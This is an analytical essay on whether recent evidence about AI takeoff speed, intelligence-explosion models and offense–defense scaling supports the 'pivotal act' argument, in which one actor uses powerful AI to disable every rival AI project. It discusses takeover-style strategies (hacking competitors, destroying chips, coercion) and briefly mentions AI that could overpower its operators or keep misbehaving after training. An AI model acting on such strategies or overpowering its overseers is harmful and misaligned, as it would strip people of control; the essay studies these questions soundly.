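# Does the 2023–2026 evidence on AI takeoff and offensive capability support the case for a single decisive act?

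## The argument for a single decisive act and its premises

A decisive act, which writers on AI risk usually call a *pivotal act*, is one action by one actor, usually with the help of powerful AI, that ends or greatly reduces the danger from everyone else's AI projects. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, and alignment is the problem of getting such a system to do what its makers intend. Yudkowsky expects an unaligned AGI to kill everyone. He also expects that once one organization can build AGI, several others will follow within about two years, and that one careless builder among them would be enough to cause this. He concludes that whoever builds AGI first and keeps control of it has to use it to stop the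 others.

The proposal is contentious because a company or a government would override everyone else in the world, by force if necessary. But the argument for it also rests on factual claims about how AI develops, and researchers collected a good deal of evidence on several of these claims between 2023 and 2026. Whether that evidence supports the argument depends on what the argument assumes.

### What counts as decisive

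The fullest definition comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI alignment. Its *Pivotal act* applies the term to actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", which includes more than stopping rivals. In one example, a limited AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Other AI projects continue, but the copies do about 27 years of work per calendar day, so they can solve the alignment problem without hurrying while little changes in the rest of the world.

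Arbital calls the term "guarded", in effect a request not to stretch it, out of worry that researchers and grant-seekers will do so. If a funder who fears human extinction offers money for AI safety, an applicant will find it much easier to write about truck drivers losing their jobs to self-driving vehicles. The applicant can then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if every link is true, the paper is only one small influence among many, and the definition excludes anything with so limited an effect.

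A card metaphor illustrates how high the bar for a pivotal act is. AI research is like dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are good and black aces are fatal. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that slows the dealing by 1% is not, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though that would still be an improvement.

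Few things meet this standard. Besides the fast-running researchers, Arbital lists human intelligence enhanced well beyond that of today's smartest people, and a limited AI that prevents hostile superintelligences from arising. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology is a borderline case. Curing cancer does not qualify, and neither does making a billion dollars on the stock market or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

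On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. He found it while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as Andreas Maier reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean* (2026). A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. By Arbital's standard this changed nothing, because every AI project that was running before the release could still run after the certification.

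So a striking feat is not yet evidence for a decisive act. The proof could become evidence about one part of the argument if someone showed how far it departed from the earlier trend in AI mathematics, or how long rival companies needed to match it. Arbital discusses a related case, a sealed-off AI whose only output is machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance. MIRI would have made such a system a research priority if anyone had found a way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable, but nobody had an obvious candidate.

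### Why a weak act would not be enough

Yudkowsky made the case for an act aimed at rivals in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster. His stock example is "burn all GPUs", in which an AI builds tiny machines that destroy all the world's graphics processing units, the chips developers use to train AI. He does not advocate this. He chose it because it slightly overestimates the power the real act would need. He also thinks that every act that would work is currently unmentionable in politics, so he uses a placeholder to discuss the scale of the act without defending a specific plan.

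The list also includes the claim that there are no "pivotal weak acts", which a harmlessly weak AI could perform and which would still stop everyone else. Yudkowsky argues that if people could stop all dangerous AI projects with the tools they have, they could do it today. They cannot, because the actors they would need to stop are unwilling and about as strong as they are. The act therefore needs an AI that can do things its operators could not work out for themselves, and they cannot rely on weakness to make such an AI safe. Milder uses of AI are safe enough but do not solve the problem. In Yudkowsky's example, setting OpenAI's GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

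In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, quotes this passage and calls the point about weak acts important. But he draws the opposite conclusion from it, arguing that if no act strong enough is safe, nobody should be urging a single actor to try one.

The reasoning also has a gap. If nobody can stop dangerous AI today, stopping it requires something new, but it doesn't follow that the new thing must be an AI too powerful to be safe. A frightening demonstration that changes governments' minds would also be new, as would a moderately capable AI that makes an international agreement easier to verify. Yudkowsky thinks such things would fall short, but that is a judgment about politics that needs its own support.

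### The five premises

Neither Yudkowsky nor his critics number the assumptions, but five of them recur in their exchanges:

1. **Abruptness.** AI capability will jump, or race ahead, too quickly for the world to adapt.
2. **Locality.** The gains will stay with one project long enough for it to act alone.
3. **Offense.** Later AI projects could do catastrophic harm that defenses cannot contain.
4. **Means.** Some AI is strong enough to carry out a decisive act and still safe enough to use for it.
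5. **Coordination.** Governments and companies will not reach the same result together in time.

If all five premises hold, the first project to build such an AI may have to use it for a decisive act. Without any one of them, the conclusion does not follow.

If takeoff is not abrupt, weaker systems cause smaller problems first and governments have years to respond. If it is not local, no one is alone in the lead, so no one is in a position to act. Yudkowsky has guessed that, in the best case, a very few actors would have AGI to themselves for three months to two years. If defenses can contain what later projects do, a careless laboratory is still a serious problem, but it does not require shutting down every laboratory on Earth. If governments and companies can achieve the same result together, the act is unnecessary. If the means premise fails, the act may be necessary but impossible, and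 attempting it could itself cause the catastrophe.

Yudkowsky's own view is closest to that bleak possibility. He thinks current methods are not on course to produce an AGI that could do something this large without killing nearly everyone. His argument is about what survival would require, not a prediction that some laboratory will manage it.

Evidence for one premise can count against another. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and a very abrupt takeoff leaves its leader little time to test the system before relying on it. Evidence for abruptness is therefore often evidence against means. Even if each of the five premises is probably true, it doesn't follow that the conclusion is. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the probability that all five hold would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The premises are not independent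 (a large sudden jump would also make a long lead more likely), so this figure is only illustrative.

### Offensive power cuts both ways

According to the offense premise, rivals are dangerous because a powerful enough AI makes attack so easy that even a project far behind the leader can do irreparable harm. A decisive act is also an attack, so the same premise makes it seem both necessary and feasible. The methods that Critch lists include hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending small robots to wreck their hardware, and threatening them until they shut down. If defense generally wins, none of these methods works, but rivals' systems are also less of a threat to begin with.

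Strong offense also helps the actor's rivals. A project six months behind, or a government that learns what is coming, can use the same cheap attacks to strike first or to retaliate. The actor therefore has to disable every serious rival, including those it does not know about, before any of them can respond. So strong offense favors a decisive act only when the actor has a large lead. With a small lead, the result is closer to a standoff in which each side is afraid to wait.

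The threat and the act need not involve the same kind of attack. If AI made it much easier to create a pandemic but did little to help anyone break into a well-defended data center, rivals would be very dangerous, and the leader would have gained almost nothing that would help to stop them. The reverse could also happen, with computer networks becoming easy to break into and biology staying hard. Evidence about one domain may therefore support one of the argument's two premises about offense, that rivals would be dangerous and that the leader could stop them, without supporting the other.

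### Critch's objections and the defenders' reply

Critch wrote two posts against decisive acts in 2022. The first is about how merely intending to carry out such an act affects an institution. The institution has to recruit people who will tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and such people work poorly with outsiders and, as the organization grows, with one another. If the team obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can react. A laboratory that plans to destroy everyone's chips also frightens its competitors into racing to get there first. In the second post, Critch adds that the laboratory's chief executive has to wonder whether employees with so few scruples about other people's property will one day leave with a thumb drive and act on their own idea of the greater good.

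This objection is to the policy people draw from the argument, and it doesn't contradict the five premises. Even if all five are true, announcing the plan could still make the outcome worse by speeding up the race.

Critch's other objection is to the coordination premise. He argues that a company developing AGI does not have to do everything itself, because it will develop surprising capabilities along the way and can show them to influential outsiders, who then help regulate the technology. He supports humanity having some means of disabling hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI laboratories to plan to build it.

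The second post calls this alternative a pivotal *process*. Critch distinguishes a pivotal *outcome*, a change that puts humanity on a safer path, from the way it comes about. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that can disable equipment running rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part of it. He considers the process safer because it can happen piecemeal, and more practical because it causes less alarm. He does not claim that humanity will solve the coordination problems involved.

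Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system sounds mild only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary." His objection to the example is fair, because a network that can destroy computers anywhere needs a great deal of coercive power behind it, whether one actor or forty built it. The objection is weaker against the general point, because sharing the power among many institutions is itself a safeguard, and Critch offered the immune system only as a simplified illustration.

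Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wrote the longest defense, also in the comments under Critch's post. He welcomes the search for pivotal processes but objects to ruling out pivotal acts. He argues that processes with many steps and participants can fail in more places, and that their complexity makes the failures harder to spot. He also distinguishes two meanings of "safer", since forbidding a project to act makes that project less likely to cause a disaster itself but may make a disaster more likely to follow if a less careful project arrives a year later. In his view, someone who thinks an act will probably be unnecessary, but sees a 10% chance that it will be the only way out, should still want people to study the option in advance.

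The 10% argument is a good reason to allow discussion of decisive acts, but a much weaker reason for any particular laboratory to plan one. The harms Critch describes begin with the plan, and they occur in the other 90% of cases too.

One commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at perhaps 2–5%. Bensinger gave the same range for pivotal processes being how the future is saved, if it is saved. The commenter attributed the disagreement partly to a deep prior about continuity, which leads people who expect AI to develop in jumps to expect rescue to come in a jump too. Bensinger rejected this and wrote that he expects a sudden takeoff because of two specific beliefs, that AGI is an invention that at some point goes from not working to working, and that general intelligence is very powerful once it works. He did not regard GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as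 a "baby AGI".

Given that reply, a long record of smooth progress in other technologies would be only weak evidence against Bensinger's view. Stronger evidence would be developers reaching general ability by enlarging and refining systems like GPT-3, without a separate invention.

### Smooth, fast and local are separate questions

The best-known case against a sudden takeoff comes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) describes a dispute between fast takeoff, "a breakthrough within a small group", and slow takeoff, a continuous acceleration spread more widely. He expects slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Someone will therefore build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system would already transform the economy and military power almost as much. Yudkowsky disputes that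 the slightly worse system would have almost as much effect. He points out that chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but nothing like a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful.

Christiano's pair of labels combines three questions whose answers can vary independently: whether progress is smooth, whether it is fast, and whether it stays with one project. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, lists speed and continuity as separate factors. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recounts its writer's long-held assumption that a slow takeoff meant one that takes more calendar time, when Christiano's term meant a smooth one. It tentatively suggests that smooth takeoffs are faster on average.

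Smoothness is the easiest of the three to measure. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. If a score has been rising by 5 points a year and one new system adds 50, the discontinuity is about ten years. AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument that large discontinuities are more likely in AI than in technologies in general, where they are very rare, but it considers the question open.

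Growth can be smooth and still become very fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for trends such as hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises with the level already reached. In the simplest version, a quantity *x* grows at a rate proportional to *x*², which gives *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)), where *k* is a constant and *T* is a fixed future date. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, for example four years, then two, then one. The curve has no jump before *T*, but people living near the end of it would have very little time to adapt. The abruptness premise covers very fast growth as well as jumps, so a smooth record does not refute it.

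Faster progress also turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. A project six months ahead of its rivals is ahead by a factor of 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and by a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. Formal models address whether six months would then be enough to disable everyone else. But a lead that had been of little use for years could become decisive if progress sped up, even if the lead in time stayed the same.

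Christiano turned his view into an economic test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has lately grown at about 3% a year, a rate that doubles output in about 23 years. Neither doubling has occurred, so the test can't yet be settled. Under the pure hyperbola, takeoff would count as slow, since the four-year doubling comes well before the one-year doubling.

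Other smooth curves fail Christiano's test. A reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1 unit, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output rises from 1 unit to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only 1/81 of a unit, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, just short of doubling. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the total grows by only half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, but if AI output grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the total nearly triples. None of these curves contains a jump, so the test measures speed at least as much as smoothness, and it doesn't measure how many companies share the growth.

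Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends, because regulation and slow adoption keep new technology out of much of the economy long after the technology works. If he is right, the test based on world output would give no warning. He and Christiano have also made competing forecasts about nearer events, which are easier to score.

### What would count as evidence

Nobody can test the whole argument by running it. What researchers can do is look for signs that bear on one premise at a time:

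| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abruptness | Single advances worth several years of earlier progress, or a smooth curve so steep that laws and defenses are always a few generations of AI behind | Steady gains on many measures, with smaller problems appearing first and institutions reacting in time |
| Locality | A leader whose advantage grows, with unreleased systems that rivals need a long time to match | Several developers reaching the same level within months, through their own research, theft or openly published models |
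| Offense | Attackers with AI doing wide and lasting damage faster than defenders with similar AI can prevent or repair it | Defenders closing weaknesses before attackers use them, or obstacles such as laboratory skill that AI does not remove |
| Means | AI completing very large tasks in the open world while its operators can reliably predict and stop it | Misbehavior that survives training or turns up in unfamiliar situations, or AI that remains too weak for the task |
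| Coordination | Agreements that collapse, or governments that see the danger and race anyway | Binding limits that rival states and companies can check and do keep |

Some of these signs are easier to find than others. New benchmark results and release dates come out every month and are evidence about whether takeoff is abrupt and local. Offensive capability is harder to judge, because a lack of recorded attacks could mean that defenses are working or that the people able to do the most harm haven't tried.

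The means premise is the hardest to support. It needs separate evidence that a system is strong enough to perform the act and that it is safe, and impressive results usually concern only strength. The evidence of safety comes from systems that could not yet perform a decisive act, in settings where a failure does not kill anyone. Yudkowsky objects that good behavior there may not carry over to a system that could overpower its operators, and that nobody can safely rehearse that situation. If he is right, good behavior in today's systems is weak evidence that a system able to carry out the act would be safe. Bad behavior is more informative, because if a method already fails on weaker systems, there is little reason to trust it with a stronger one.

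## Mathematical models of takeoff and of attack against defense

Researchers have built simple mathematical models for two of the five premises, abruptness and offense. The takeoff models describe how the pace of AI research changes once AI does the research. The conflict models describe how an attacker's chances change when attackers and defenders both get stronger.

### When AI does the research

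Most takeoff models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why economies need more and more researchers to keep technology advancing at the same rate. For AI the equation is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, meaning how much work developers get out of a given amount of computing power. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers. *R* is research effort, which until recently meant human researchers, and *c* is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress when λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% when λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, so with a larger β, each improvement slows the next one more.

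If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, research effort grows in proportion to *A*, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Substituting *A* for *R* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so its direction depends on how λ compares with β, which researchers usually express as the ratio *r* = λ/β. If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without new hardware, which they call a *software intelligence explosion*. If *r* is below 1, each doubling of *A* takes longer than the one before.

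If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, then *r* is 1.25. If the first doubling takes 6 months, each later doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before, and the first five take about 23 months in total, compared with 30 at a constant pace. If β is 1.2 instead, *r* is 0.83, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the first five take about 40 months.

An *r* above 1 therefore does not mean an overnight jump. In the accelerating case, software still needs almost three years to become 1,000 times as efficient, and doublings take a week only once it is about 12 million times as efficient. The equation makes *A* infinite after 46 months, but real software would reach some limit first. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden separately estimate *r*, which determines whether progress accelerates, and how far software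 can improve before it reaches that limit.

The value of *r* also matters for the locality premise. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path six months behind, without copying anything, and the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's when the leader completes its first doubling. If *r* is 1.25, the gap grows to a factor of about 3 after the leader's fifth doubling and about 8 after its tenth. If *r* is 0.83, the gap shrinks to about 1.5 by the fifth.

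The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to build each AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around this loop the *generation time*. A microphone near a loudspeaker works in a similar way, because the noise gets louder in steps, each lasting as long as the sound takes to travel from one to the other. Ord proves that capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless generation times shrink toward zero, however much each generation adds. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases as λ/β.)

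Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle into a faster but steady exponential, and finally level off. Even the steady phase could be very fast. If each generation doubled the efficiency of software and the shortest possible generation took a month, software would become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate their ratio, *r*. If software has improved at a constant rate, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*.

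Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this to recent data. Each year, AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which makes *r* about 1.07.

Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 report for the research organization Forethought that automating AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion. Ege Erdil and colleagues had studied computer chess in 2024. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers.

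| Estimate | Central *r* | Range | Field or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mostly language models, compared with laboratory staff |
| Eth and Davidson | none | 1–4 | Several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |

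Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. In the worked example, a value of 1.25 produced acceleration and 0.83 produced slowdown, but these data are too imprecise to distinguish between such values.

The measured *r* depends on what counts as research effort. Measuring effort by papers on language models leaves out ideas that came from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think the true *r* may be higher than measured, because the missing academic research probably grew more slowly than research at the AI companies.

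Counting computing power as a research input lowers the estimate. Ho and Whitfill also give growth rates for OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT. Dividing software progress by staff growth alone gives an *r* of about 1.3. But OpenAI's spending on computing power grew faster than its staff, and when both count as inputs, weighted by cost, *r* falls to about 0.96. Tadepalli's 1.07 uses staff alone, so the same adjustment would probably bring it below 1.

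Treating research effort as one quantity has a more basic problem. Under Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *efficiency*, the work AI does per unit of computing power, from *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

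An explosion requires fast enough progress on both efficiency and capability. If AI becomes cheaper to run but people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, those people eventually limit overall progress. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming cheaper, the same number of AI workers has to cover more work. Tadepalli puts the return to research at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, inferring the second partly from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are so poor.

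The more useful result is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulated explosion happens, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. That rate has to be measured, because no model can supply it, and the estimates that Tadepalli combines range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

Both *r* and the usual threshold describe a world where AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study today's mix of people and AI, and ask how much a slightly better model adds to research output. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Assuming that software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, they find that progress would sustain its own acceleration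 if each extra ECI point raised research output by 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive over that period, as the engineers reported, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average, and they also think the effect of each point has been growing, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

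### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

So far research effort has grown in step with the number of AI researchers. But AI researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Economists would ask whether computing power and researchers are *substitutes* or *complements*. Buses and trains are substitutes for many commuters, so a city short of trains can run more buses. Buses and drivers are complements, so a city that has enough drivers for its buses gains nothing by hiring more. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input caps output, and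 at 0 the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers.

It is plausible that better thinking can substitute for computing power in AI research, and also plausible that it can't. Better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, which reduces the computing power they need. But promising ideas eventually need a test at large scale, which better thinking can't replace.

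Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the test is still whether *r* exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, fixed hardware caps research effort, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. They find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an intelligence explosion without help from AI.

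They tried to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by buying much more of it per employee, the two inputs are probably substitutes. In the first version of the analysis, they found that companies had done this, and they estimated σ at 2.58.

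The second version accounts for the growing size of AI models. An experiment that was informative for a small model in 2016 may not be very informative about a model thousands of times larger, so the relevant input may be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. With that input, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would make researchers and large experiments strict complements.

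Neither result is strong. The data consist of 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that the news outlet The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so the data contain almost no information about what happens when that number changes. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

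Ho and Whitfill examine the case in between, where σ is exactly 1. Adding researchers always helps in this case, but it helps less if computing power does not grow too. To account for this, they multiply *r* by the share of research spending that goes to people, which they put at about a third. All the central estimates in the table are then below 1, with the highest falling from 1.89 to 0.63. Only a few of the ranges still extend above 1.

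Even if limited computing power eventually stops the loop, progress could first become very fast. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives an example in which extra researchers and extra computing power are equally valuable today and σ is about 0.83, which makes them mild complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then raise software progress to about 30 times its present pace. By the same formula, the ceiling would be about 5 times the present pace if σ were 0.7, and only twice if σ were 0.5.

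At 30 times the present pace, a month would bring as much software progress as two and a half years do now. Few institutions could adapt to that, so the abruptness premise could hold even if *r*, adjusted for computing power, is well below 1. The case for a decisive act therefore depends more on the size of the temporary speedup than on whether progress would in theory accelerate forever.

One commenter on Davidson's post argued from history that computing power and research labor cannot be strong complements. Computing power for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while frontier research labor had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If each input strictly limited the other, companies should have ended up with far more chips than their researchers could use, yet they kept spending heavily on both. The commenter also imagined an AI company staffed by aliens who think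 ten times more slowly than people and are no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company would surely make much slower progress, the commenter argued, and it would be a strange coincidence if faster and better minds stopped helping at exactly the level of today's researchers.

Davidson accepted the historical argument against models that use raw computing power, but thought it much weaker against models that count large experiments, because the number of such experiments has changed far less than computing power. He called the argument about aliens probably the strongest against the models that count experiments too, though not devastating.

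Research on the origins of past software progress gives the bottleneck view more support. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), the improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and validate. Tadepalli summarizes a related study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues break down a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attribute a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that help at any scale. If those proportions held, developers with a fixed stock of chips would miss most of the gains that an extrapolation of past progress predicts.

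The bottleneck could ease if AI became better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size can run a thousand times as many. A one-time gain of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion, but steady improvement might. Companies can also use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, a possibility that the models with fixed hardware leave out.

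Other bottlenecks would remain. If the cost of training has two equal parts and AI can reduce only one, eliminating that part would make training only twice as efficient, and progress would slow again until AI could reduce the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They also think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than on messier work. An AI that is superhuman at research with checkable answers might still be unable to carry out a decisive act, which would require dealing with companies, governments and physical machinery.

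Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their results. They acknowledge that testing whether an innovation works at the largest scale would take as much computing power as the largest training runs, and few organizations have that much.

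### When both sides get stronger

The offense premise depends on the *offense–defense balance*, which is how costly it is to attack compared with preventing or absorbing the attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, treat the balance as something that can shift as both sides invest more, though people often discuss it as a fixed property of a technology, with fortresses, for example, favoring defense. They model the shift with *contest success functions*, formulas that calculate the attacker's chance of success from the two sides' investments.

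In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on undiscovered software flaws, growing investment by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. For example, if each side has only a few soldiers along a border, the defender cannot guard every stretch, and doubling both armies mostly helps the attacker push through a gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further growth on both sides helps the defender. They suggest that this pattern may help explain the effect of AI systems that essentially scale up existing capabilities.

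A small calculation shows the same pattern for software. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share *p* of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it found and the defender missed, which number 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*). That number is 90 at *p* = 0.1, peaks at 250 at *p* = 0.5, and falls to about 10 at *p* = 0.99. So if AI makes both sides much better at finding flaws, software first becomes less safe and then much safer.

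This happy ending depends on the assumption that the defender fixes everything it finds. If it fixes only a share *f*, the number of usable flaws is 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *fp*):

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes 90% | Defender fixes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 91 | 97 |
| 50% | 250 | 275 | 425 |
| 90% | 90 | 171 | 657 |
| 99% | 10 | 108 | 696 |

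Repair hardly matters when each side finds few flaws, because the two sides seldom find the same ones, but it matters more than anything else when both find almost everything. If *f*, the share of found flaws that the defender fixes, is less than half, the later phase that favors defense never arrives, and every improvement in search leaves the attacker with more usable flaws. Determining *f* requires records of real repairs.

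The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since attackers and defenders may use the same AI models and find the same flaws. This overlap would leave the attacker with nothing if defenders repaired every flaw they found, but with 30% repair it would only reduce the number of open flaws at *p* = 0.99 from 696 to 693. The calculation also leaves out time. If a defender takes three months to fix everything, the attacker has three months to use the flaws that both have found.

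The damage also depends on how likely each open flaw is to let an attacker in, not just on the number of flaws. Suppose each open flaw independently has a 1% chance of giving an attacker a way into a particular data center. With 10 open flaws, the chance of at least one way in is about 10%. With 250 it is about 92%, and with 696 it is nearly certain. If each flaw had a 50% chance instead, 10 would make a break-in almost certain, and the defender would lose even in the best case in the table.

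In a decisive act, the leading project would attack rivals that have weaker AI. If the leader finds 90% of 1,000 flaws and a rival finds and fixes only 50%, the leader can exploit 450, compared with 90 if the rival also finds and fixes 90%. The calculation doesn't show how many months of lead would produce a gap that large. The leader also has to disable every serious rival. If it has an independent 90% chance of disabling each of ten rivals, its chance of disabling all of them is only about 35%.

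### When defense fails

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, the defender can eventually gain the advantage. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers what would happen if some technology never allowed that. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably solve global coordination problems or stop small groups from doing things almost everyone opposes, and people's motives vary so much that almost any action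 will appeal to somebody.

His best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but that is a fact of physics that nobody chose. If people could have made a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a battery, a few murderous people could have destroyed cities repeatedly.

Ordinary standards of defense would not contain such a threat. Suppose a million people could cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is about 63% a year. A defense that stops 99% of attempts lowers the chance of a catastrophe to about 1% a year, which is still nearly 10% over a decade. If AI makes the capability available to a hundred million people, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 63% a year even with the same defense. A bank can tolerate a defense that fails one time in a hundred because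 it can absorb the loss and improve its security before the next attack, which would not be possible in Bostrom's scenario.

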